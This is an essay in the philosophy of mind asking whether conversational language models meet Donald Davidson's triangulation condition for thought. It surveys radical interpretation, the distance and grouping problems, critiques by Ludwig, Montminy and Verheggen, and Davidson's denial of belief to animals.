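# Do language models trained on human conversation meet Davidson's triangulation condition for thought?

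## What does it mean to ask whether a language model triangulates?

Triangulation, in the work of the American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003), is a situation in which two creatures respond to the same thing in the world and to each other's responses to it. For example, a parent and a small child stand at a fence, looking at a cow. The child says "cow", and the parent says "yes, a cow". Further along the fence, the child says "cow" at a horse, and the parent says "no, that's a horse". The child, the parent and the animal are the three corners of a triangle. Two of its sides connect each person to the animal, and the third connects the two people, who are watching and listening to each other.

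In *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, Davidson (2001) argued that a creature can have beliefs only if it has responded together with another creature to a world they share, and has communicated with that other creature about it. He concluded that animals without language have no beliefs. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, can converse fluently on almost any subject. They learned to do so from an enormous body of human writing, some of it by people who had seen the things they wrote about. Asking whether a language model triangulates means asking whether its training or later use puts it at one corner of a triangle, with another creature and the world they share at the other two.

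Davidson's example was a child learning the word "table". The child has to see tables as similar to one another. The teacher has to see them as similar too, and to hear the child's various attempts at the word as attempts at the same word. The child also has to notice that the teacher approves when it makes that sound near a table. This works only if the two are alike in some inborn ways, and Davidson concluded that nobody can be a speaker without "others enough like oneself".

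The name comes from an analogy with measuring distance. Someone standing in one spot can tell which direction an object is in, but has to move and take a second sighting to work out how far away it is. Two people can supply both sightings without moving, and Davidson compared the language between them to the base line that joins the two points. Ludwig, in *Triangulation Triangulated*, distinguishes two uses of the idea in Davidson's work. One is to explain how anyone could acquire the concept of objective truth, the idea that things may not be as one believes they are. The other is to settle which of a thought's many causes it is about. James, in *Triangulating Triangulation*, adds that Davidson never used the phrase "triangulation argument", and that triangulation is better seen as a model he used in several arguments. So a language model might conceivably do well when judged by one of these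 uses and badly when judged by another.

### What counts as a thought

Davidson uses "thought" to mean propositional thought, a state such as a belief, desire or intention whose content one can state in a "that" clause. The child's belief that there is a cow in the field, for example, is true or false depending on what is in the field. Desires fit this pattern less obviously, since people say they want an apple rather than that something be true. Davidson replies that nobody just wants an apple. They want it in their hand or stomach, so they want it to be true that the apple is there. Telling colours apart, learning from experience and reacting to new things as one reacted to old ones do not by themselves count as propositional thought.

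A true report of such a state can become false when one description of an object is replaced with another description of the same object, which helps to identify these states. A belief is about its object under one description and not another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives the example of Galileo, who believed that the Earth moves. The Earth is also the planet of Davidson's birth, but nobody would report that Galileo believed that the planet of Davidson's birth moves, because he died centuries too early to believe that.

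Suppose the child does believe that there is a cow in the field. Davidson holds that the child must then have more than a few other beliefs, such as that a cow is an animal, that it moves by itself, and that it is still the same cow after it walks behind the barn. He thinks such beliefs largely make the first one a belief about a cow rather than about a large brown shape. Davidson, whose own example is a cat, says there is no fixed list of required beliefs, but a person with no beliefs of this sort would not have the concept. Philosophers call this view holism about belief.

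Having a concept takes more than sorting things correctly. Davidson remarks that mice are very good at telling cats from trees, lions and snakes, but he does not think they have the concept of a cat. To have it, a creature must be able to make sense of misapplying it, of judging something to be a cat that isn't one. Its beliefs must also be logically coherent, at least roughly, or there is no saying what any of them is about. They need not be perfectly consistent, and Davidson points out that the logicians Frege and Quine both wrote books based on inconsistent logics. Finally, a creature with beliefs must have desires, because beliefs show in what a creature does, and it acts to get something it wants.

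If this is right, thoughts arrive "only as a matched set", and so do meaningful words. Davidson says you could train a mouse with suitable vocal cords to say "cheese", but the word would mean nothing when the mouse uttered it. He admitted that this makes it hard to describe a child who uses a few words in the right places. We have vocabularies for mindless nature and for minds, but he knew of none for what lies in between. Anyone who tries to describe a language model has the same problem.

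### Interpreting a speaker from scratch

Davidson approached meaning by asking how someone could work out what a speaker means and believes from observable evidence alone. He called this radical interpretation, adapting it from a thought experiment by his mentor, W. V. O. Quine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the steps. A linguist watches a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, the speaker says "Gavagai!", and the linguist notes that the speaker holds this sentence true while a rabbit is in view. After enough such occasions, she concludes that speakers of this language hold "Gavagai!" true when, and only when, they can see a rabbit. She then infers that the sentence is true, for a given speaker at a given time, if and only if a rabbit is visible to that speaker at that time. Awkward cases can help her settle what a word means, as in a variant that Davidson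 gives. The speaker says "raton" at a skilfully made mechanical mouse, and the interpreter exposes the mechanism to find out whether the word covers toys or the speaker has made a mistake.

This procedure has a gap, because what people hold true depends on both what their words mean and what they believe. A man who says "Gavagai!" when he sees a rabbit might mean "rabbit", or he might mean "squirrel" and have mistaken the rabbit for one. The linguist cannot observe meaning or belief on its own, so she relies on the principle of charity. She assumes that the speaker reasons more or less logically (coherence) and that he believes roughly what she would believe in his place, above all about things in plain view (correspondence). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the name is misleading, since the principle has nothing to do with goodwill. If the speaker is too inconsistent, there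 is nothing to interpret. The linguist can still decide that he is wrong about something when what she knows of him makes a mistake the more reasonable explanation.

### How a conversational model is made

A conversational language model starts out as a program that predicts text. It handles text in tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", according to Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. Developers collect a very large body of writing (encyclopedias, books, academic articles, websites, computer code) and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. Given "The cat is on the", a trained model might put "mat" first. An untrained model does no better than chance, because its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that turn its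 input into its output, start at random values. After each prediction the training procedure shifts the weights slightly, so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability. In symbols, training looks for weights that make this quantity small:

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t in a training text, θ is the model's weights, and p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model assigns to xₜ given the tokens before it. Σₜ is the sum over every position. The logarithm is close to 0 for a probability close to 1 and a large negative number for a tiny probability. Because of the minus sign, the loss L is low when the model assigned high probabilities to what people actually wrote.

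The formula specifies the target of training, but not what the weights come to do to reach it. Every x in the formula is a piece of text, and no symbol stands for a cow. Concluding from this that the system can have nothing to do with cows would commit what Millière and Buckner call the Redescription Fallacy. They compare it to arguing that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings.

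A model trained only to predict text continues it fluently but has no built-in tendency to produce what is true or useful. Developers therefore adjust the weights further, in a step called preference training, so that the model gives the kind of answers human raters prefer. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. When somebody chats with the model, its input, called the context, is the conversation so far. The model produces its reply one token at a time, and each new token is added to the context for the next.

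Context can change a model's behaviour a good deal. If the user types a few English sentences with their French translations, then an English sentence alone, the model will supply the French. But the conversation doesn't change the model's weights. A child whom a parent corrects at the fence remembers the correction afterwards, whereas a model's replies can reflect a correction for as long as it remains in the context. The next conversation begins without it unless the software puts the old text back in or the developers train the model again.

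### Why the case is hard

Davidson worked out his condition with animals and infants in mind. A dog shares fields, cats and people with us but has no language. Davidson even grants that some animals without language show the three-way pattern, which can be called primitive triangulation. His examples are fish in a school, which react to one another's movements, and monkeys, which react to one another's alarm calls. A text-only model, one whose training and input consist entirely of text, is the opposite case. It has language, or at least a command of sentences far beyond any animal's, but it appears to lack the surroundings that a dog shares with us. Until recently, everything that could talk had a body and surroundings, so nobody had to say what would follow if something had language without them.

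Like text-only language models, people learn a great deal from words alone. Davidson discusses someone who knows of guanacos (wild relatives of the llama) only from books. He says such a person can have beliefs about guanacos by way of other words and concepts, such as "llama" and "animal", but that "somewhere along the line" direct exposures must tie thought and language to the world. A human reader has had plenty of those exposures. The writers of a model's training text had them as well, but it is not obvious whether their exposures could tie the model's words to the world. Many current systems also accept images and operate software, so the text-only model is now more of a clean test case than a typical product.

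### Three questions to keep apart

Discussions of language models and meaning tend to run together three questions:

1. Do a model's words refer to things? When a model produces the word "cow", is that word about cows?
2. Does the model itself have thoughts? Does it, for instance, believe that cows eat grass?
3. Is Davidson right that thought requires triangulation and communication?

Words can refer even if the thing that carries them doesn't think. The word "guanaco" in a printed field guide refers to guanacos, though the guide has no beliefs. Someone could likewise say that a language model's words refer because of the people whose writing it was trained on, but that the model has no thoughts. Whether Davidson is right is a separate question, which people disputed without reference to language models. Someone who is sure that dogs have beliefs already has a reason to reject his condition,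 and could then say either that language models think or that they don't. Davidson said that his considerations "do not constitute anything like a demonstration or proof", and that they rest partly on what he thought we know about "creatures like us". James, who defends the idea of triangulation, reports that most commentators have found it "entirely unconvincing".

Whether a model meets Davidson's condition therefore tells us about its thoughts only if we also take a view on whether he is right. A model that fails the condition has no thoughts if he is right, but its failure may mean nothing if he is wrong. Passing is harder to interpret because the condition has two parts. The first, the three-way pattern of responses, is in Davidson's view necessary for having concepts but "not sufficient". The second, communication, does require thought in his view, because understanding what another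 person says requires already having beliefs about a world shared with that person. An observer can describe the three-way pattern without first deciding whether either party has a mind, which James considers an important feature of the account, but saying that a model communicates in Davidson's sense already implies that it thinks.

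## Why would it take two creatures to settle what a thought is about?

Davidson's first argument for triangulation rests on externalism, the view that what a word or thought is about depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. He held that a very simple thought, such as "There's a cow," is about cows because cows have typically caused thoughts like it. This history also explains how someone can have that thought when no cow is present.

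Davidson's account did not originally involve a second creature. In *Externalisms* (2001), he recalls having said that an observation sentence gets its content from its "common cause", meaning whatever was common to the causes of one speaker's utterances of it. Quine asked him, in conversation, which cause he meant. Davidson eventually worked out an answer that requires a second creature in "Three Varieties of Knowledge" (1991), "The Second Person" (1992) and "The Emergence of Thought" (1999).

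### One response, many causes

In "The Second Person" (quoted at length in Thornton's 2021 blog essay *Triangulation*), Davidson considers a dog that has learned to salivate when a bell rings. We naturally say that the dog is responding to the bell. But the bell makes the air near the dog's ears vibrate, and the air stimulates its nerve endings, so why not say that the dog is responding to one of those? The same question arises for a child who says "table" when there is a table in the room. There is even some reason to choose a cause at the surface of the child's body, because the right pattern of stimulation there always produces the word, whereas a table produces it only when conditions are good. The chain of causes also extends back beyond the table, to the making of the table and eventually to the Big Bang.

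The child's response has proximal causes at the surface of the body and distal causes further out, and something has to settle which of them the word is about. In *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, Verheggen (2017) calls this the distance problem.

Even if we solve the distance problem and know that the cause of the child's "cow" lies out in the field, we also have to say what makes the causes of the child's various utterances similar, because "cow" is a word for a kind of thing. The causes are all cows, but they may also all be large, brown and near a fence. Davidson points out that "any set of causes whatsoever will have endless properties in common". The child's own behaviour doesn't settle which properties matter. A child who responds in the same way to two animals is grouping them together, but any two responses are also alike in some respects and different in others, so we would have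 to say which of those respects matter. This is the grouping problem. Verheggen calls it the aspect problem, and includes in it the question of how much of a cause is relevant. A child who says "table" could be responding to the table, to its colour or surface, or to the table together with part of the room.

In everyday life nobody hesitates to say what a creature is responding to. Davidson's explanation is that we group bells with other bells and tables with other tables without effort, so when we watch a lone creature, we pick out the cause by our own sense of similarity. Without us, he thinks, nothing would pick it out. For a creature on its own, he wrote, "there can be no answer to the question" of what it is responding to, however much evidence we have. And if there is no answer to what a supposed thought is about, he saw no sense in calling it a thought.

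### What the second creature adds

Davidson develops his solution through an example in which someone watches a lioness chase a gazelle. The lioness turns whenever the gazelle does, so the watcher concludes that she is after the gazelle. But he chose the gazelle as the relevant object because it caught his own attention. When a second lioness joins the hunt, he can compare what the two do at the same times and places and look for a common cause of their movements. His choice of object then no longer depends only on what he happens to notice.

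The watcher still makes the comparison, though, and Davidson wants the lionesses to be able to make it. He therefore adds that they hunt together, each watching how the other reacts to the gazelle's turns. This is primitive triangulation. Without the mutual response, a field of sunflowers would also count as triangulation, since they all turn towards the same sun. Davidson denies that sunflowers are following a rule, because they have no concepts to misapply.

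"The Second Person" uses the example of a child learning the word "table" and an adult who finds the same things similar. Lines drawn from each of them towards the world meet at the table, and Davidson locates the cause there. In "Three Varieties of Knowledge", he adds that each person connects the other's reactions with their own sensations at the time. The two don't have to react in the same way. One may say "cow" and the other "vache", or one may run while the other cowers, as long as each reacts consistently and learns what triggers the other's reactions.

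The whole argument, condensed from Ludwig's longer reconstruction, goes like this:

1. A basic thought is about whatever has typically caused thoughts like it.
2. Any response of a lone creature has many causes, at many distances, and there are many ways of grouping those causes as similar.
3. Nothing about the lone creature singles out one cause and one grouping.
4. When two creatures respond to the same thing and to each other, the causal lines leading to their responses meet at that thing, and this singles it out.
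5. Their dealings are complex enough for us to credit them with thoughts only if they amount to communication.
6. So a creature has thoughts only if it is, or has been, in communication with another creature.

### Which causes of "cow" are left?

Step 4 is easiest to check with an example. The parent and child are back at the fence, and the child says "cow". The table lists some of the causes of the utterance, starting inside the child and moving outwards.

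| Candidate cause of the child's "cow" | Does it also cause the parent's response? | Once the parent joins in |
|---|---|---|
| Activity in the child's brain | No | Drops out |
| Stimulation of the child's retina | No | Drops out |
| The light entering the child's eyes | No | Drops out |
| The side of the cow that faces the fence | Yes | Remains |
| An undetached part of the cow | Yes | Remains |
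| The cow | Yes | Remains |
| The cow and the patch of field around it | Yes | Remains |
| The ancestors of all cows | Yes | Remains |
| The Big Bang | Yes | Remains |

The first three rows are Davidson's own examples of what two observers of a cow do not share. Something very similar happens on the parent's retina, but it is a separate event. Everything nearer to the child than the cow's surface affects only the child, or nearly so, and this is a real difference between a lone observer and a pair.

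The other rows are more of a problem for Davidson. In a later essay he suggested that a thought is about the nearest cause the two responses share. That would rule out the ancestors and the Big Bang, but it might also rule out the whole cow, since the side facing the fence is nearer.

We can also narrow the list by comparing occasions. The child also says "cow" at a black and white animal in a barn, so the word isn't about brown things or things in fields. Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, presents this comparison as Davidson's way of settling which aspect of the object matters. The procedure is sensible, but we could use it just as well with a child who had never met a parent, so it gives no reason to think a second creature is needed.

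Comparing occasions cannot separate a cow from an undetached cow part, such as a leg still attached to the cow, because wherever one is present, so is the other. The example follows Quine, who used it to argue that nothing finally determines which of these a word refers to. Davidson agreed, and did not expect triangulation to settle the matter. Montminy (2003), in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, finds this puzzling. If people can have thoughts even though nothing settles whether "banana" means bananas or undetached banana parts, Montminy sees no good reason why a lone creature cannot have thoughts just because nothing settles whether it is responding to a banana or to its own sensory stimulation.

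### Two people and a television

Ludwig's main objection is that two creatures face the same problem as one. In *Triangulation Triangulated*, Ludwig imagines two people watching the news on an old television and making the same exclamation. The common causes of their exclamations include the image on the screen, the electron beam that produced it, the signal that drove the beam, the events in the studio, and the distant events being reported. Watching every evening doesn't help, because a similar chain of causes leads to their responses each time. We notice the chain in this case because people built it, but Ludwig argues that there is always one. Anything from which light could have reached an event in time may have contributed to it, and many causal lines can be traced back through these possible causes.

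The grouping problem also arises with two creatures. A creature that responds to cows is equally responding to things of some long and peculiar type, "A or B or C", provided that a rough law connects that type with the response. If we allow such types for one creature, we have to allow them for two. If we exclude them because they strike us as unnatural, we are relying on facts about our own minds, which Ludwig objects that Davidson can't do. Davidson wanted facts about thought and meaning to be fixed by facts that anyone could observe without assuming that anybody has thoughts.

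The claim that other thinkers find the same things similar as we do is also only an empirical assumption. Ludwig mentions creatures that attend chiefly to smells or sounds, and ones that might track magnetic fields. He sees no reason why a thinker as such would have to share our sense of similarity, which matters for any candidate as unlike us as a language model. Davidson could respond that some indeterminacy is harmless, as he did about undetached parts. But Ludwig replies that Davidson would then have to say the same about the lone creature, and would lose his argument that a second creature is needed.

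In his 2020 paper, Ludwig turned this into a direct comparison between you and Robin, an exact physical duplicate of you formed by a quantum fluke from sand, sea water and coconuts on a desert island. Robin has never met anyone. Robin appears to build a shelter, seems disappointed when a blackberry bush turns out to be bare, and arranges stones on the beach in the shape of the word "HELP". The obvious way to interpret this behaviour is the way we would interpret yours if you were stranded there. But if Davidson is right, and some radically different interpretation fits Robin's behaviour equally well, then nothing settles what Robin is thinking about.

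Now suppose that Friday, a duplicate of your best friend, appears on the other side of the island. If there is a radical interpretation of Robin, there is one of Friday too. The two meet and argue about blackberry bushes. The ordinary interpretation of Robin fits with the ordinary interpretation of Friday, and Ludwig asks why the two radical interpretations shouldn't fit together as well. If they do, meeting Friday has not helped settle what Robin is thinking. Davidson could still say that a thinker must be able to speak to others and interpret them, but he would have to give up the claim that it must actually have done so.

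Ludwig doesn't produce a radical interpretation or prove that two of them would fit together. But whoever says that a second creature makes the difference must prove it, and pointing to where two causal lines cross isn't enough, because they cross at too many places.

### Crusoe and the banana

Montminy describes a Robinson Crusoe who, unlike Defoe's, has been alone on his island all his life. This Crusoe says "banana" when he sees bananas, and Montminy assumes for the sake of argument that he is otherwise disposed to talk like an English speaker. Davidson held that such a person would have no thoughts.

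Montminy argues that how things seem to Crusoe can't settle whether he is responding to bananas or to patterns of light, because things would seem the same to a brain in a vat with the same experiences. A better argument that he is responding to bananas appeals to perceptual constancy. As a banana comes closer, its image on his retina grows, but the banana doesn't seem to. Crusoe can also recognise bananas by smell, touch and taste. Many different routes therefore lead from the banana to his response, and those two points are the only ones where all the routes meet.

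This looks like triangulation by one person, with several senses in place of several people. Montminy doesn't think it works, because we can collect all the stimulations that would get Crusoe to say "banana" into one large class, and nothing said so far shows that Crusoe is responding to bananas rather than to members of this class. So Montminy takes Davidson's problem seriously. He also accepts that a second person changes something, because when Friday arrives, the banana causes responses in both men, while Crusoe's stimulations cause a response only in Crusoe.

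Montminy questions whether the meeting has to take place. Suppose Crusoe says "banana" before he meets Friday, and again in an identical situation afterwards. Since Davidson isn't claiming that Friday teaches Crusoe to pay attention to bananas instead of his own stimulations, the two occasions differ only in his past, and Montminy can't see why this should change what Crusoe's word is about. Someone could have landed on the island earlier and worked out what Crusoe was responding to. At most, then, a thinker must be *capable* of triangulating, though Montminy leaves open whether thought also requires a history of dealings with an environment. If he is right, whether a language model can think depends less on what it went through in training and more on what it can do now.

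Montminy has a second objection, which applies even after Friday has arrived. Suppose Crusoe's word "banana" means "stimulation originating from a banana", which covers anything a banana is disposed to produce that could affect our senses. Every banana is disposed to produce such stimulation, and there is none without a banana, so "There is a banana" will be true in exactly the same circumstances whether "banana" means the fruit or the stimulation. We can adjust the rest of his vocabulary to match, so that "is ripe", for instance, means "is a stimulation originating from a ripe thing". If Crusoe protests that he is talking about the common cause of his response and Friday's, we can reinterpret the words "common cause" in the same way.

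Pointing at the banana doesn't settle what the creature means, Montminy says, because the same question arises about our own words. He doesn't conclude that nobody has thoughts, because he thinks this ambiguity is as harmless as the one about undetached parts. In his view, we can still say that "banana" refers to bananas, since that sentence is true on either interpretation.

A defender of Davidson could answer that the causal pattern fixes the reference of "banana" whether or not Crusoe can describe it. This is a fair reply to the point about the words "common cause", but it doesn't explain why this causal pattern, rather than any other that Crusoe takes part in, fixes reference. If the defender says that interpreters would naturally choose this pattern, the explanation again depends on what people find natural.

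### Who does the selecting?

Critics accuse Davidson of arguing in a circle here. If Crusoe's word is about bananas because Friday groups bananas together, something must already settle that Friday is grouping bananas and not his own sensory stimulations. If Friday's concepts settle it, Friday had thoughts before the triangle was complete.

Davidson had seen this danger in other people's theories, and complained that "we move in a circle" when we explain concepts by appealing to what is natural for us, because our concepts are what make it natural. He thought triangulation was the only possible way to face the difficulty. An outsider who watches an isolated creature brings his own categories into the description, whereas in a triangle each party does its own classifying while watching the other do the same. Thornton is not persuaded. He asks why, if triangulation works by drawing on what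 two people find natural, it isn't enough to draw on what one person finds natural.

The fullest reply is in *Donald Davidson's Triangulation Argument* (2016), by Robert Myers and Claudine Verheggen. Verheggen, who wrote the part on thought and language, gives up much of what the critics attack. She thinks the distance problem isn't really a problem, since we can correctly describe even a creature that never triangulates as reacting to things around it. She thinks the grouping problem is the serious one, and she agrees that primitive triangulation does nothing to solve it, because however many creatures react alike, they could all be reacting to any of many aspects of the same thing.

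Her solution is for speakers to pick out the relevant aspect by communicating. Suppose the child says "cow" at a painted wooden cow, and the parent says "no, that's only a statue". After enough exchanges like this, the two have worked out that the word is for a kind of animal and not for a shape. They can use different words for it, but they have to agree on what each of them means. Once they have agreed, it is no longer up to them whether a particular thing in a field is a cow. This sets a higher standard for a language model than responding to the same cause as its user, because the model would also have to help settle what their words are for.

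To settle what its thoughts are about, a lone creature would need to distinguish between things that are similar and things that merely seem similar to it. Verheggen argues that only communication makes this distinction available. She draws on Davidson's separate argument from error, which says that nobody can grasp the difference between true and false belief without communicating. In the example in her book, two people who have been picking blackberries come to a bare bush. One says it is the bush they picked from before, now empty, and the other says they took a wrong turn. Neither can settle the question just by choosing an answer. According to Verheggen, a lone picker can draw whichever conclusion she likes, and it will be right by her own standards.

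Verheggen admits that her account is circular, since people who communicate already mean something by their words. She denies that the circle is vicious, because she isn't trying to build meaning out of something simpler. She offers necessary conditions for words to have meaning, and doesn't claim they are sufficient. Ludwig had asked what the behaviour of a pair adds to that of a lone creature, if we describe both without assuming any thoughts. Verheggen (2020), in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, answers that this is the wrong test, because someone who could only watch Robin and Friday, and never talk to them, could not interpret them either. She supposes instead that the lone creature has thoughts, and asks whether it could come to grasp the difference between being right and seeming right. She concludes that it couldn't, and so had no thoughts after all. When she makes the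 same supposition about two people who talk to each other, she finds no such obstacle.

Thornton accepts this procedure but thinks that the lone thinker can pass the test. She could have a map of the wood, with the distances between the trees marked in paces. If she took a wrong turn, she should find different landmarks from the ones she would find at the old bush. She may therefore settle on one explanation and later discover that she was mistaken. Ludwig similarly says that acting on a wrong decision often has consequences that show it to be wrong.

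Myers and Verheggen's book answers this kind of objection by saying that the lone thinker would already have to understand that two of her utterances can contradict each other, and are not just different noises. Triangulation was supposed to explain that understanding. Thornton replies that if the lone thinker lacks it, it is hard to see how she would get it from meeting someone else who lacks it too.

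Verheggen has a good answer to the charge of circularity if the aim is only to describe how meaning and communication fit together, since a circular account can still be true and informative. But such an account isn't enough to rule out a lone thinker, because Verheggen grants the talking pair their thoughts before asking what they can do with them, and her critics can grant the same to Robin or Crusoe. Whether a lone thinker is possible then depends on whether a creature could discover by itself that it had been wrong. Davidson's case against beliefs in animals depends on the same question.

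## Why does Davidson deny beliefs to animals, and does the denial stand?

Davidson concluded that creatures without language have no beliefs, because he thought they could never grasp that they had been wrong. He argued for this in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and more fully in "Rational Animals" (1982). Before writing the second essay, he gave talks on the subject under the title "Why Animals Can't Think", which he admitted was tendentious. He saw no reason to be less kind to creatures without thoughts than to creatures with them.

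### The dog and the oak tree

Davidson's main example comes from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases the neighbour's cat towards an oak tree, but at the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple. The dog doesn't see this, so it paws at the oak's trunk and barks into the branches. Someone watching from a window would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm held that they would almost surely be right.

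In "Thought and Talk", which uses a squirrel instead of a cat, Davidson (1975) concedes that it isn't difficult to credit the dog with such a belief. In "Rational Animals" he tries to show that it is. The oak is also the oldest tree in view. We could ask whether a person believes that the cat climbed the oldest tree in view, but it is hard to make sense of this question for a dog. Yet a belief is about its object under one description and not another, as with Galileo and the Earth, so if the dog has a belief about the tree, some descriptions should fit that belief and others shouldn't.

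A defender of animal belief could say that the dog believes, of that particular tree, that the cat went up it, without saying how the dog thinks of the tree. Davidson replies that the dog must still think of the tree in some way. To think of it as a tree, the dog needs general beliefs about trees, such as that they burn, just as the child at the fence needs general beliefs about cows. Wherever we start, he says, we soon reach beliefs that we have no idea how to look for in a dog, and without them the belief about the cat looks doubtful too.

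Hans-Johann Glock, in *Animals, Thoughts and Concepts* (2000), agrees with Davidson that beliefs come in groups but thinks a small group is enough for a simple belief. He proposes that animals can have the thoughts that nonverbal behaviour could express. A dog can show by its behaviour that it believes the cat is up the tree, but nothing it could do would show that it believes the tree is the oldest in sight, so we have no reason to credit it with that second belief.

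Ludwig reaches a similar view through Davidson's own comparison between describing minds and measuring temperature. The Fahrenheit and Celsius scales describe the same temperatures equally well, because we choose where to put zero and how large to make a degree. Our concepts are richer than a dog's, so there may likewise be many equally good ways to describe its state of mind in our words. Ludwig concludes that our words make finer distinctions than the dog does, and that this is no reason to doubt that it has beliefs.

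Davidson wrote that considerations like the oak tree example suggest, by themselves, only that "there probably can't be much thought without language". He granted that we have no practical alternative to explaining and predicting what animals do by crediting them with beliefs and desires, but he denied that this makes the explanations true. Someone who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles might have no better way to explain one than to say that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. That person would be justified but wrong, because the desire belongs to the people who designed and built the missile. Davidson admitted that dogs are far more like us than missiles are, and that we often have no better explanation of what they do than one that cites beliefs. To deny that dogs have beliefs, he therefore had to find something that thought requires and only language can supply.

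### The argument from error

Davidson thought he had found it in the grasp of error, the understanding that what one believes may differ from what is so. Put together from the two essays, his argument runs as follows:

1. Every propositional attitude requires beliefs. A creature that hopes to catch a cat must have some beliefs about cats.
2. To have a belief, a creature must have the concept of belief.
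3. To have the concept of belief, it must grasp that a belief can be false.
4. Only communication in language gives a creature this grasp.
5. So only a creature that communicates in language has beliefs, or propositional thoughts of any kind.

The conclusion doesn't mention any species. Davidson happened to believe that human beings alone have language, but he treated that as a separate matter.

Davidson uses an example about surprise to support the claim that belief requires the concept of belief. Suppose you believe there is a coin in your pocket, then you empty the pocket and find no coin. If you only lose that belief, you have changed your mind but aren't yet surprised. Surprise requires you to notice the contrast between what you believed and what you believe now, which means having a belief about a belief. Davidson distinguishes being surprised from being startled, which a creature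 without beliefs could be.

Davidson claims that any single belief needs a general stock of beliefs, and that nobody could have that stock without being open to surprises of this kind. He even says that surprise about some things is necessary and sufficient for thought in general. He doesn't claim that whenever we think something, we also think about our thinking it. Malcolm says that the dog can believe that the cat went up the oak but cannot "have the thought" that it did, because having the thought requires being aware of one's own awareness. Davidson thinks a creature has to meet this higher standard to believe anything at all.

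Davidson then says that linguistic communication would show that a creature grasps the contrast between what it believes and what is so. To understand what you tell me, and especially to disagree with it, I must take us both to be talking about one world that either of us could be wrong about. Kathrin Glüer's handbook chapter, also called *Triangulation*, points out that Davidson needs more than this. To deny beliefs to animals, he must show that communication is necessary for thought, not just sufficient. Of this stronger claim Davidson wrote, "I confess I do not know how to show this." He said he had no idea how else a creature could arrive at the concept of objective truth, and he offered the comparison with measuring distance instead of a proof.

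Davidson says that there is no thought where the right complex pattern of behaviour is missing, and that he thinks the pattern exists only in creatures with language. This is a stronger claim than the one some readers attribute to him, which is only that we could never confirm that animals think.

### What exactly do animals lack?

Davidson denies beliefs to animals, but they meet part of his condition for thought. The monkeys in his example of primitive triangulation make three different alarm calls, depending on whether they see a snake, an eagle or a lion. The other monkeys climb, run or hide, depending on the danger, sometimes without having seen it themselves. The monkeys have learned to react to one another, whereas fish in a school seem to do so by instinct. So primitive triangulation already includes a shared world and mutual response.

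Triangulation between animals even includes something like error. A monkey that has learned to associate a call with snakes will expect a snake when it hears the call, and sometimes there won't be one. Davidson says that such failed expectations introduce the possibility of error. But in his view, the monkey can't judge that there was a snake and then judge that this was false. For that, the two monkeys would have to communicate in whole propositions. One would have to be able to tell the other that there is a snake in the grass, and the other would have to be able to understand this and deny it.

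It isn't obvious why the failed expectation has to involve another animal. A dog that has learned to expect food when a bell rings may hear the bell and get nothing. Davidson would presumably reply that nothing distinguishes a dog that was wrong about the bell from a dog whose surroundings have changed. But the monkey is in the same position when it hears the call and finds no snake. If failed expectation isn't enough for the dog, it isn't enough for the monkey either, even with other monkeys present, and the argument depends entirely on language.

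A text-only model may fail at the opposite corner of the triangle from animals, the world, because it has many sentences about snakes but has never encountered one. A model can readily supply much of the evidence that Davidson found lacking in Malcolm's dog. If you tell it the story and ask whether the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, it will answer, and it can also produce general statements about trees. But a system that has only text may lack even the three-way pattern that Davidson finds in a school of fish.

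### Does a believer need the concept of belief?

Many critics reject Davidson's claim that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief. Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, argues that on the most plausible consistent readings of Davidson's arguments, the evidence falsifies one premise or another. Much depends on what "concept of belief" means. It might mean a fairly developed idea of mental states that represent the world and can misrepresent it. Having this idea may well require language, but then it is unclear why a dog would need the idea to believe that its bowl is full. Or the phrase might mean only some sensitivity to the difference between how one took things to be and how they turn out. Believers may well need that sensitivity, but whether animals have it is then an open empirical question.

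Small children are a problem for the demanding reading. In one test, a child watches a doll called Maxi put his chocolate in a cupboard. While Maxi is away, his mother moves it to another cupboard. Most three-year-olds say that Maxi will look for the chocolate where it is now. They seem not to grasp that he has a false belief, yet they talk and appear to have many beliefs themselves. Davidson could say that they show some grasp of error in other ways, such as by being surprised or saying "no" to a parent who calls a cow a horse. This is reasonable, but it lowers the standard, and the same lower standard must then apply to apes and dogs.

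Tyler Burge objects to Davidson's whole approach in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). In his view, objectivity begins with perception, long before a creature has a concept of it. As an object moves nearer or further away, the light reaching an animal's eye from it changes, but the animal's visual system can still represent the object as having a constant size. The object's size determines whether that representation is accurate, even if the animal can't think about accuracy. According to Bar-On's *Crude Meaning, Brute Thought* (2019), Burge allows such objective representations even to arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders. Burge accuses Davidson and others of requiring a creature to represent for itself the conditions that make objective representation possible.

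Davidson had granted that animals distinguish shapes, colours and sounds without entertaining any proposition, so he could accept most of Burge's facts and still deny that perceiving amounts to believing. He could also raise the previous section's problem of ambiguous causes by asking what makes the animal's perceptual state about the object rather than the light. Burge would answer that vision science already explains what animals do by reference to objects at a distance, without appealing to a second creature.

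Burge's argument leaves open whether a spider believes anything. But if a creature's perceptual state can be wrong even though the creature has no idea that it could be, then being capable of error doesn't always require grasping error, and Davidson needs to explain why it would in the case of belief. His coin example doesn't explain this, because the man who empties his pocket is an adult who already has the concept of belief, so his surprise can involve it. We could also describe a simpler creature that expected something in a certain place, found nothing there, and looked elsewhere. Davidson would refuse to call this expectation a belief, and he would need a further argument to justify that.

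### Finding out alone that one was wrong

Even if Davidson is right that believers need a grasp of error, he still has to show that they can get it only through language. Ludwig traces this step to the assumption that a creature has a concept only if its experience gives it occasions to use that concept. The assumption can be stronger or weaker in two ways. It may require the creature to have actually used the concept, or only to be able to use it. It may also require the creature to use the concept correctly, or only in circumstances that seem right to the creature.

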